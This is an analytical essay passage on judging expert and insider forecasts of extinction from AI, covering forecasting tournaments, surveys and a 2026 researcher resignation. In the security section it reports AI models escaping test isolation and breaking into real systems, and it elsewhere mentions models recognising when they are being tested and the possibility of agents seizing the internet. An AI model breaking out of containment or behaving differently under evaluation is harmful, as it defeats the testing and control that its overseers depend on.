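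People can easily mistake skill at building AI for skill at forecasting its effects. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are good at some parts of their job and poor at others, and that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell which parts are which. For example, auditors may be reliable on unpaid invoices but much less so on signs of fraud. Confidence is a poor guide to skill, because people feel sure when their evidence is consistent, even if it is weak. A novice can therefore learn very little from how certain a famous researcher sounds about extinction.

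Kahneman and Klein, however, were writing about intuitive judgements, which come to mind without being worked out. Step-by-step reasoning from how developers train AI to how they might lose control of it is different, and it could be sound even in a field without feedback. In that case, a novice needs to see the reasoning, and an expert's feel for the subject adds little.

### Four months of argument

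If experts cannot learn from feedback, they might still learn from one another. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI, forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the participants debated again and could revise their forecasts. Participants could earn money for persuading others. Because the long-range questions could not be settled until 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's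 forecasts.

In the tournament, the AI experts' median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The often-quoted figures of 6 and 1 per cent are for extinction from any cause. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

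The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) point out that a quarter of the experts gave 0.25 per cent or less and a quarter gave 12 per cent or more. Those two figures differ by a factor of 48, whereas the experts' median was only about eight times the superforecasters'. A novice who decides to trust AI experts over superforecasters therefore still faces a larger disagreement among the experts.

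Ideal reasoners who disagree should usually move closer together once they learn each other's views and evidence. Karger and colleagues suggest that the participants instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for decades. They support this by reporting that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it surpasses humans would honestly forecast the same way. The most worried people also overestimated how worried the other participants were, which is harder to explain by their views on AI.

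Participants may also have argued less than one would expect over four months. Some later said they were tired by the time the groups merged, that nobody had to post in the final discussions, and that comment threads were a poor place to settle such complex questions. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. In 2023 the institute ran a smaller study with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical, and it traced much of their disagreement to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

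The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The gap between the experts' forecast of 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent may therefore be partly due to differences between the two communities, and not only to the experts' knowledge of AI.

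### Scoring the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Language models also scored far higher than expected on three standard tests. Across the four results, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

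The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so they were less surprised by it. This gives a novice some reason to prefer the experts' view of how fast AI improves. However, four such results all reflect the same general progress in AI, so they don't count as four separate tests.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts may tend to expect a lot from the technologies they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology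 without any special insight into either.

Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

The organisers had also hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose extinction forecasts to trust. They found no significant link between that accuracy and forecasts of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently put the long-term risks higher or lower than the least accurate quarter did. Track record is one of Goldman's tests for choosing between experts. Novices can see the experts' track records in this case, but cannot use them to decide which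 experts to believe about extinction.

Accuracy about capabilities is still relevant to part of an extinction forecast. Such a forecast combines the chance that very powerful AI will arrive with the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Suppose a superforecaster puts the first at 20 per cent this century and the second at 1.9 per cent, which gives a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction. If recent progress persuades them to raise the chance of arrival to 80 per cent, the chance of extinction rises to about 1.5 per cent. But the second probability depends on whether an AI system would want to harm people, whether its developers could stop it, and whether it could reach everyone. Solving Olympiad problems does not answer those questions, and the scored forecasts did not test them.

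The superforecasters seem to have reasoned in roughly this way. According to a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, their estimate of extinction from AI more than quadruples if they assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, arrives by 2070. So for anyone who now thinks AGI by 2070 is likely, the superforecasters' reasoning would lead to a figure above 1.5 per cent, rather than the 0.38 per cent they gave.

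The next group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. Even if the experts clearly won on that question, it would be evidence of skill at forecasting AGI's arrival, not its effects.

### Benchmarks and consequences

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has reviewed forecasts that 421 people made about AI in 2025. Nearly three quarters claimed professional or academic experience in AI, but the great majority of those had five years or less. Three quarters of the forecasters thought that AI able to do every human job would have more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to something as bad as extinction.

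| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software faults fixed | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks completed | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
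| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The first five rows cover AI's performance on tests, and the forecasts were close or fairly close except on cybersecurity. The last two cover AI's effects on business and public opinion. Only a year ahead, forecasters guessed about half the true revenue and more than three times the true level of public concern. They also gave just a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear danger from its models from medium to high, which it did. Two rows and a rating are not much evidence, and the revenue forecasts started from an outdated figure, though Epoch AI doubts that this explains the whole miss. Still, the results are what Kahneman and Klein would predict, since developers get frequent, clear scores from benchmarks but no similar feedback on AI's effects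 on society.

People who expected AI to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so these results again give almost no basis for deciding which group to believe about the long run.

A larger project may eventually provide better records. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has put regular questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The first three rounds covered AI progress, science and the adoption of AI, but included no question about the probability of extinction. Computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry gave similar answers. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, not far from the number expected by chance. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the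 experts, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

Even this panel may have been too cautious about AI. Its median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. The most sceptical quarter gave 30 per cent or less. Live Science (September 2026) reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that OpenAI had since published a solution, found by its AI agents, to the one on the equations of fluid flow. The median expert had thought such a result more likely than not, so the forecast was not far wrong, but the solution came 14 years before the question's deadline.

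The panel also shows how easily a figure can be misreported as a probability. The institute at first announced that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose that description in 2030. A pollster may expect a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote and be 90 per cent sure of their victory. Similarly, an expert might be almost certain that 23 per cent of the panel will call progress rapid. A member of the institute's staff defended the wording, but the institute later corrected its report.

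### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the tournament. When they answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent from any cause and 2 per cent from AI. The graduates had no special knowledge, but their median was within a percentage point of the AI experts' median.

The institute then asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after giving them examples of other probabilities, such as a coin toss (1 in 2), a person's lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn's chance of becoming US president (1 in 10 million). With this format, the median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5 per cent (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

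These people probably had no definite probability in mind. They seem to have thought extinction possible but very unlikely, and to have chosen whatever number seemed to express this on the scale in front of them. On a percentage scale that is a low whole number, but after a list of examples that runs to 1 in 10 million, it may be smaller still. The institute changed the examples and the odds format at the same time, so the examples may have mattered as much as the format. The lower answer isn't obviously their real opinion either, since it implies that extinction from AI is less likely than a given baby becoming president.

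This result came from members of the public, so it does not by itself discredit the experts' numbers, though critics sometimes cite it as if it did. Superforecasters work with small probabilities all the time, and many of the tournament's experts had settled views before they arrived, so the format would probably affect both groups less. How much less is unknown, and even a much weaker effect could matter, since a tenfold drop would take the AI experts from 3 per cent to 0.3, below the superforecasters' figure. The concern is greater for Grace's surveys, which also asked for percentages. Many of her respondents had barely considered extinction before, so in this respect they may have been more like the college graduates than specialists.

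### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, though they don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. They think a government that imposes burdens on people, for example by restricting the release of open AI models, owes them a justification that a reasonable person could accept. A probability can provide that justification only if evidence or sound reasoning supports it.

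Narayanan and Kapoor consider three possible bases for estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The first is the record of similar events, which insurers use to estimate a driver's risk, but no past events resemble extinction from AI closely enough. The second is a theory of how the event would come about. Astronomers can calculate the odds of an asteroid wiping out humanity from thousands of small impacts and the physics of large ones, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. The third is the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". To them, the reasons that participants in a forecasting tournament gave for their forecasts seemed much like anyone's speculation about superintelligent machines.

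They argue that even a good forecasting record would not show skill at forecasting extinction, because it can hide large errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they are asked about. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1 per cent, even for one-in-a-million events. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The usual rules also penalise forecasters far more for dismissing something that happens than for overrating something that doesn't, which gives an unsure forecaster a reason to report a higher probability.

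The calculation depends on mixing a few very rare events with many ordinary ones. The error would show up much sooner in a record made up only of rare events. If someone gave each of 200 unrelated disasters a 3 per cent chance, and those forecasts were accurate, about six should happen. If the true probability were 0.38 per cent, probably one or none would happen. Researchers could in principle compile such a record, but it would cover events such as bank failures and dam collapses, and skill at forecasting those might not carry over to superintelligence.

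Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who insists on using the numbers should prefer the superforecasters', because past research found domain experts less accurate. But in the tournament's own results, which came out after their essay, the two groups were equally accurate overall, and the experts did better on AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that precise figures help to communicate concern. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put p(doom) at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They disagree with the substance of the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement but admire its bluntness in giving no number.

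Grace gives the usual reply, that a government has to act on some guess anyway. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving probabilities to one-off events that are hard to model, including the destruction of humanity by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this in principle and say they object to the quality of these particular numbers. Yet they also write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the danger were negligible, and the same reader asked why policies should not also have to work if the danger is high.

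The reader's objection is good. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of it by placing the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That rule is reasonable for most laws but less convincing here, because allowing a dangerous technology also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it.

A probability of doom already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it, which another reader raised as a difficulty for both sides. A forecaster might give a low figure because they expect governments to regulate AI strictly. An official who cited that figure as a reason not to regulate would be undermining the assumption behind it.

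Officials can sometimes make a decision without settling on one estimate of the risk. Suppose a safety rule would halve extinction risk, and officials would consider it justified if it removed at least 0.1 percentage points. The rule would remove 1.5 points if the AI experts' estimate of 3 per cent is right and 0.19 points if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is right, so it is justified on either estimate. Suppose a halt to AI development would also halve the risk, but is so burdensome that it would have to remove a full percentage point to be justified. The halt would be justified at 3 per cent but not at 0.38 per cent, so the disagreement between the two groups matters a great deal for that decision. If the risk is 1 in 30 million, neither measure is justified.

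## Insiders' warnings, their motives and their sincerity

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the number of views at 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike drew when he resigned from OpenAI.

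The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that Coxon said the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would happen later, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

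Coxon also wrote about his colleagues, saying that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) prints a fuller text, in which he adds that this is not a marketing stunt and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

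Less than 90 minutes later, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he stressed that the risk from current models was low, and that he was concerned about AI systems that help to build ever more capable successors.

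Other staff joined in over the next two days, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects many of their posts. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that his day job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded, saying he didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced models, said more senior employees were generally more concerned.

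People with longer records also lent support. Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. Paul Christiano, who once worried that eager respondents had inflated Grace's survey results, joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon's posts. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the race risky and favoured voluntary slowing and binding rules, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

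Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked the industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could catch up. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports his warning that large numbers of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet within six months. Within hours, Altman agreed with the essay and Musk replied, "Dario is right."

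### The people who rejected the warning

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, responded to Coxon at a defence conference on 10 September. He said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity, and that "one well-written tweet" had gathered up every fear of change. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with the government could reduce the harms. Four days later, President Trump called the premise of Amodei's essay a "sick conspiracy" (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026). Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

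Neither man gave a reason to think that developers can control a superintelligent system. Michael's remedies might help with unemployment or cyberattacks, but a market reduces a harm by punishing companies after customers have suffered from it, which would be too late in the case of extinction.

Security specialists disagreed with the insiders about events that had already happened. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Coxon said this was part of why he spoke out. That month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It first described these mainly as operational failures. After finding a fourth in September, it put more emphasis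 on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall asked specialists about these break-ins. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said that they had "generally been security incidents", and that better security practice was a more attainable starting point than alignment. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was more worried. Existing defences assume human attackers, who need sleep, and she thought that thousands of coordinated AI agents would eventually get in.

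These specialists did not say that extinction was impossible, and Dinaburg declined to predict the future. They disputed whether the break-ins are early signs of AI escaping control or a faster version of an old problem. A model that breaks out of a poorly isolated test is some evidence for both views, since the isolation was flawed and the model exploited the flaw.

### What an insider is in a position to know

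Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, gave the most useful reply to Coxon. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) begins by defending Coxon against personal attacks. The Daily Wire had complained that Coxon was not a senior employee and had clearly joined Anthropic with quitting in mind. Others called him entry-level, which Marcus thinks absurd because Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

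Marcus says that Coxon, after three years at the two companies, can presumably testify to views that are common there, though presumably not universal. He thinks this testimony was the most important part of the thread, and he counts Hubinger's reply as corroboration. But he sees "less reason to believe" that people at these companies understand how the world works beyond their technical expertise. An extinction forecast depends on matters such as war, which he says they know nothing about. He accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually and that AI carries many real risks, but he does not think machines are trying to take over now or will be soon.

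Mizrahi distinguishes expertise from being in a position to know. An employee who hears colleagues express fear over lunch is an excellent witness to that fear. If a thousand employees confirm it, the public can be very sure that many people at the laboratories are afraid, but it still needs a reason to think their fear matches the danger. A company's employees could all be wrong, especially if people with the same worry tend to apply there.

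The replies to Coxon are limited even as evidence of opinion inside the companies, because employees chose whether to post. An employee who thought Hubinger's figure was silly had little reason to contradict a senior colleague in front of 40 million viewers. The posts show that many staff, including some senior ones, are worried, but they do not show what share.

Insiders also know things about present systems that outsiders cannot easily check. Coxon told Axios that models now recognise when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is perhaps the best testimony in the episode, because it concerns a present fact within his own job and embarrasses his employer. A layperson can accept it with far more confidence than his estimate of extinction risk. It also supports the third step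 of Linch's argument, that developers can only train a system and hope.

His access to unreleased models does less to support the estimate, because he says the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. He may be right about their judgement of social effects, but AI's progress surprised the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament less than it surprised the superforecasters.

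Marcus is also more confident than his argument justifies. If laboratory staff lack the broad knowledge needed to forecast extinction, it isn't obvious that a cognitive scientist knows enough to rule it out. He may disagree with Hubinger less than it seems. Marcus denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030, while Hubinger puts the chance by 2036 at more than 10 per cent, and a person could consistently accept both claims.

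### What critics think the warnings are for

For years, critics have described extinction warnings as marketing. When the 22-word statement came out in 2023, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* treated it as probable hype. Such complaints usually mix several accusations, which need different evidence.

Some critics say that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the product is. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both feeds hype and feeds on it. If a technology could destroy humanity, the thinking goes, it must be important enough to deserve a massive share of society's resources. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI regularly sound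 the alarm while raising capital at historic levels. Marcus agrees, and says that venture capitalists invest billions more every time someone screams that AI will kill us all.

None of this shows that the warnings brought in the money. Investors could also see fast-growing revenue and improving models, and they might have invested just as much in companies that never mentioned extinction. At the least, a company does not need to predict doom to attract money, since Meta spent enormous sums on AI during years when LeCun, its best-known AI scientist, was dismissing the danger.

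Seymour's version of the charge is unusual because he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He thinks they have confused two senses of "goal". Engineers may find it convenient to describe a language model as having goals, but he says it has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. He thinks the frightening stories depend on treating this convenient description as a real cause. A sincere person can make this mistake and still help to sell the product. Evidence of sincerity therefore does not rebut Seymour's argument, and a rebuttal would have to address whether such systems can pursue an aim against their makers' wishes.

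Another accusation is that warnings invite rules that shut out rivals. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, describes this as the familiar response whenever Amodei writes about danger. She rejects it because she believes he feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming. Rules could plausibly shut out rivals, however. A hypothetical $50 million compulsory safety audit would be a minor expense for Anthropic but would put most start-ups out of business. Amodei's essay also proposes that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace of development, and a cartel might also want the leading sellers to agree to slow down together.

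But a general slowdown would hold back the leaders most and give everyone else time to catch up. Amodei also proposed that outside evaluators get the same access as employees inside the leading laboratories, and he committed Anthropic to this immediately, before any rival had agreed. A draft bill of Anthropic's that leaked in October is better evidence for the charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. This suggests that the company wants rules it finds acceptable. It is weaker evidence of a plan to exclude competitors, since overriding state laws would have helped them too.

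The third complaint is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. Critics cited by Popular Science in 2023 pointed to biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and AI's energy use. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the threat of apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. The critics mostly assume that people who hear about extinction care less about these harms, though this is an empirical question. Axios observes that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

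Even if warnings about extinction are a distraction, whether that is a fault depends on how likely extinction is. Critics who make this complaint have already decided that extinction is very unlikely, and they need a separate argument for that. Leigh Phillips made roughly this objection to his own side in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published the day after Seymour's essay. He argues that the Left should use unions and state regulation to confront the real dangers, without dismissing them as hype or demonising the whistleblowers.

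### What the warnings cost

People who defend the insiders usually point to what they gave up. Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) notes that he was a lead signatory of the 22-word statement that month. After he left, he had no product to promote. He also criticised the technology on which his reputation rests, and he has said part of him regrets his life's work. The financial sacrifice was probably modest, though, because he was 75 and ready to retire.

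Coxon gave up more in proportion to what he had. Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. This is a good but incomplete answer to the claim that he was promoting the company, because he still holds equity in OpenAI. Its value might rise if investors decide that AI is overwhelmingly powerful, or fall if governments restrict it. He has also become famous, but he said he was leaving the industry altogether, which makes career advancement an unlikely motive.

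Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance that humanity survives, and that he expected many colleagues across the industry would do the same. Zeteo asked whether they would still say so once the company's share offering had made them rich. A bigger problem is that nobody is offering Thomas this trade. He may well mean what he wrote, but Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity because Coxon gave something up.

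Another reply is that the fear is older than the companies. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called the claim that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because these concerns go back decades and he had been in the field much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic had existed. He conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Christiano in 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. He therefore cannot have adopted the worry to sell Claude, although he could have found since then that it helps sales.

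### If they believed it, they would stop

Many people find it hard to believe that anyone would build a machine they think has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. The Current Affairs article *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states this objection in its title, and the computer scientist Cal Newport reacted similarly to Hubinger in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The objection can mean either that the insiders don't believe what they say, or that they believe it and are behaving terribly.

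The laboratories answer that stopping alone would not help, because careless developers would win the race if careful ones left it. Suppose a researcher thinks that superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction if her company keeps going, and a 12 per cent chance if it drops out. By her own estimates she makes the world safer by staying, so she can sincerely believe the risk is 10 per cent and still help to build the technology.

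Her conclusion depends entirely on her estimate of a 12 per cent risk without her company. If the company also pushes its rivals to hurry, the risk without it might be only 8 per cent, and then she should leave. Nobody can measure either number, and the people who estimate them have interesting, well-paid jobs that depend on the answer.

History gives some reason to suspect that they get it wrong. Seymour points out that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind. Amodei and others later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic as a more safety-minded alternative. Both times, people worried about a race added another competitor to it. Coxon told Axios that people inside the laboratories sometimes have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps them justify pushing ahead. Marks named commercial pressure as one reason companies continue,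 so the race argument is not their only motive.

Staying in the job is therefore only slight evidence that a researcher is insincere. Suppose 70 per cent of researchers who truly believed in the danger would stay, along with 98 per cent of those who did not. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Hubinger was sincere should lower that to about 42 per cent on learning that he has stayed. His statements and the embarrassment they caused his employer could easily raise it again.

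If the race argument is sincere, the companies should want rules that slow everybody down, since such rules would remove their excuse for continuing. Krueger thinks they do want this. He describes their leaders as desperate for something to defuse the race, though they generally do not believe anything can. Endorsing a slowdown commits them to little while one remains unlikely, and their conduct in September 2026 fits Krueger's account only partly. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, but Grech found that neither had defended it in the days after Trump attacked it. Musk had also signed the pause letter of March 2023 and launched his own AI company that same year.

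The objection is stronger as a moral criticism. Even if a researcher is right that her presence lowers the risk, the rest of humanity has not agreed to let her company take a 10 per cent chance with their lives. This criticism assumes that the insiders mean what they say.

### How much a motive matters

A motive weakens a warning as evidence by making the speaker more likely to give it when there is no danger. The likelihood ratio measures this effect. Suppose that insiders would warn with a probability of 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not, because warnings are good for business or because many people in the laboratories are pessimists. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1, so the warning provides almost no evidence. A layperson who had put the probability of danger at 10 per cent would raise it to about 11. If insiders would warn with a probability of only 0.1 when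 there is no danger, the ratio is 9, and the same layperson should raise it to 50 per cent.

In both calculations, insiders nearly always warn when the danger is real. The calculations differ only in the false-alarm rate, which is how often insiders would warn if there were no danger. Most of the argument about motives is about that rate.

Critics mention Anthropic's share offering more than any other fact. On 1 June 2026, three months before the warnings, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Many observers read Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or calculated fear marketing ahead of the sale, which Axios reported could value the company at $2 trillion. The sale took place in November.

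The offering meant that employees with shares could gain or lose a great deal of money by what they said in September, but it is much less clear whether their warnings raised or lowered the price. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* called possibly ending civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" for the lawyers to write up. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that the prospectus would list public antipathy towards the company's products and data centres as a key risk. If warnings frighten buyers and encourage regulation, employees with shares speak against their own interest and the false-alarm rate is low, but if warnings persuade buyers that the product is almost magically powerful, the rate is high. The sale does not settle which is true, since investors may have bought the shares because of the warnings, despite them, or without thinking about them.

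Money is only one source of false alarms. Safety researchers have a profession because people think AI is dangerous, so even honest researchers have some reason not to find the danger trivial. Campaigning organisations need donors, and Marcus estimates that people warning of doom have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars. Someone who has feared AI since 2010 may keep warning about it regardless of how the latest models behave.

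Evidence that a researcher is sincere can add only so much weight to her warning, because she may be honestly mistaken. Suppose she would come to believe in the danger 60 per cent of the time if it were real and 30 per cent of the time if it were not. If she warns only when she believes in it, her warning is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, a ratio of 2. If she would also warn half the time when she did not believe in it, for the sake of her shares, she would warn 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 65 per cent of the time if it were not, a ratio of about 1.2. Proof of her sincerity would restore the ratio to 2, but no sacrifice, however impressive, could raise it further.

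Krueger's point that the worry is decades old is strong evidence against a marketing plot, but it also shows that some people were sounding the alarm long before powerful AI systems existed. They might be doing so today even if AI were perfectly safe. A change of mind is more informative. Christiano had long believed that AI posed a risk, but he said recent progress led him to see a meaningful chance of losing control very soon. He apparently adjusts his view in response to what AI systems do, which makes his warning more useful evidence for a novice.

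Insiders' motives for staying silent also need examining. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth safety departure or mass statement from the industry since 2023, and a doubter may wonder why there haven't been hundreds. Part of the answer is in "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. The signatories listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, and said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not retaliate against employees who go public after other channels fail.

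If such agreements halve the chance that an employee speaks out, whether or not the danger is real, the probability of a warning falls from 0.9 to 0.45 if the danger is real and from 0.1 to 0.05 if it is not. The ratio is still 9, so the warnings that do get out are as strong as evidence as before. But silence becomes far less reassuring. An employee's silence would cut the odds of danger to about a ninth of what they were if employees could speak freely, but only to about three fifths under the agreements.

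### Sceptics with something to sell

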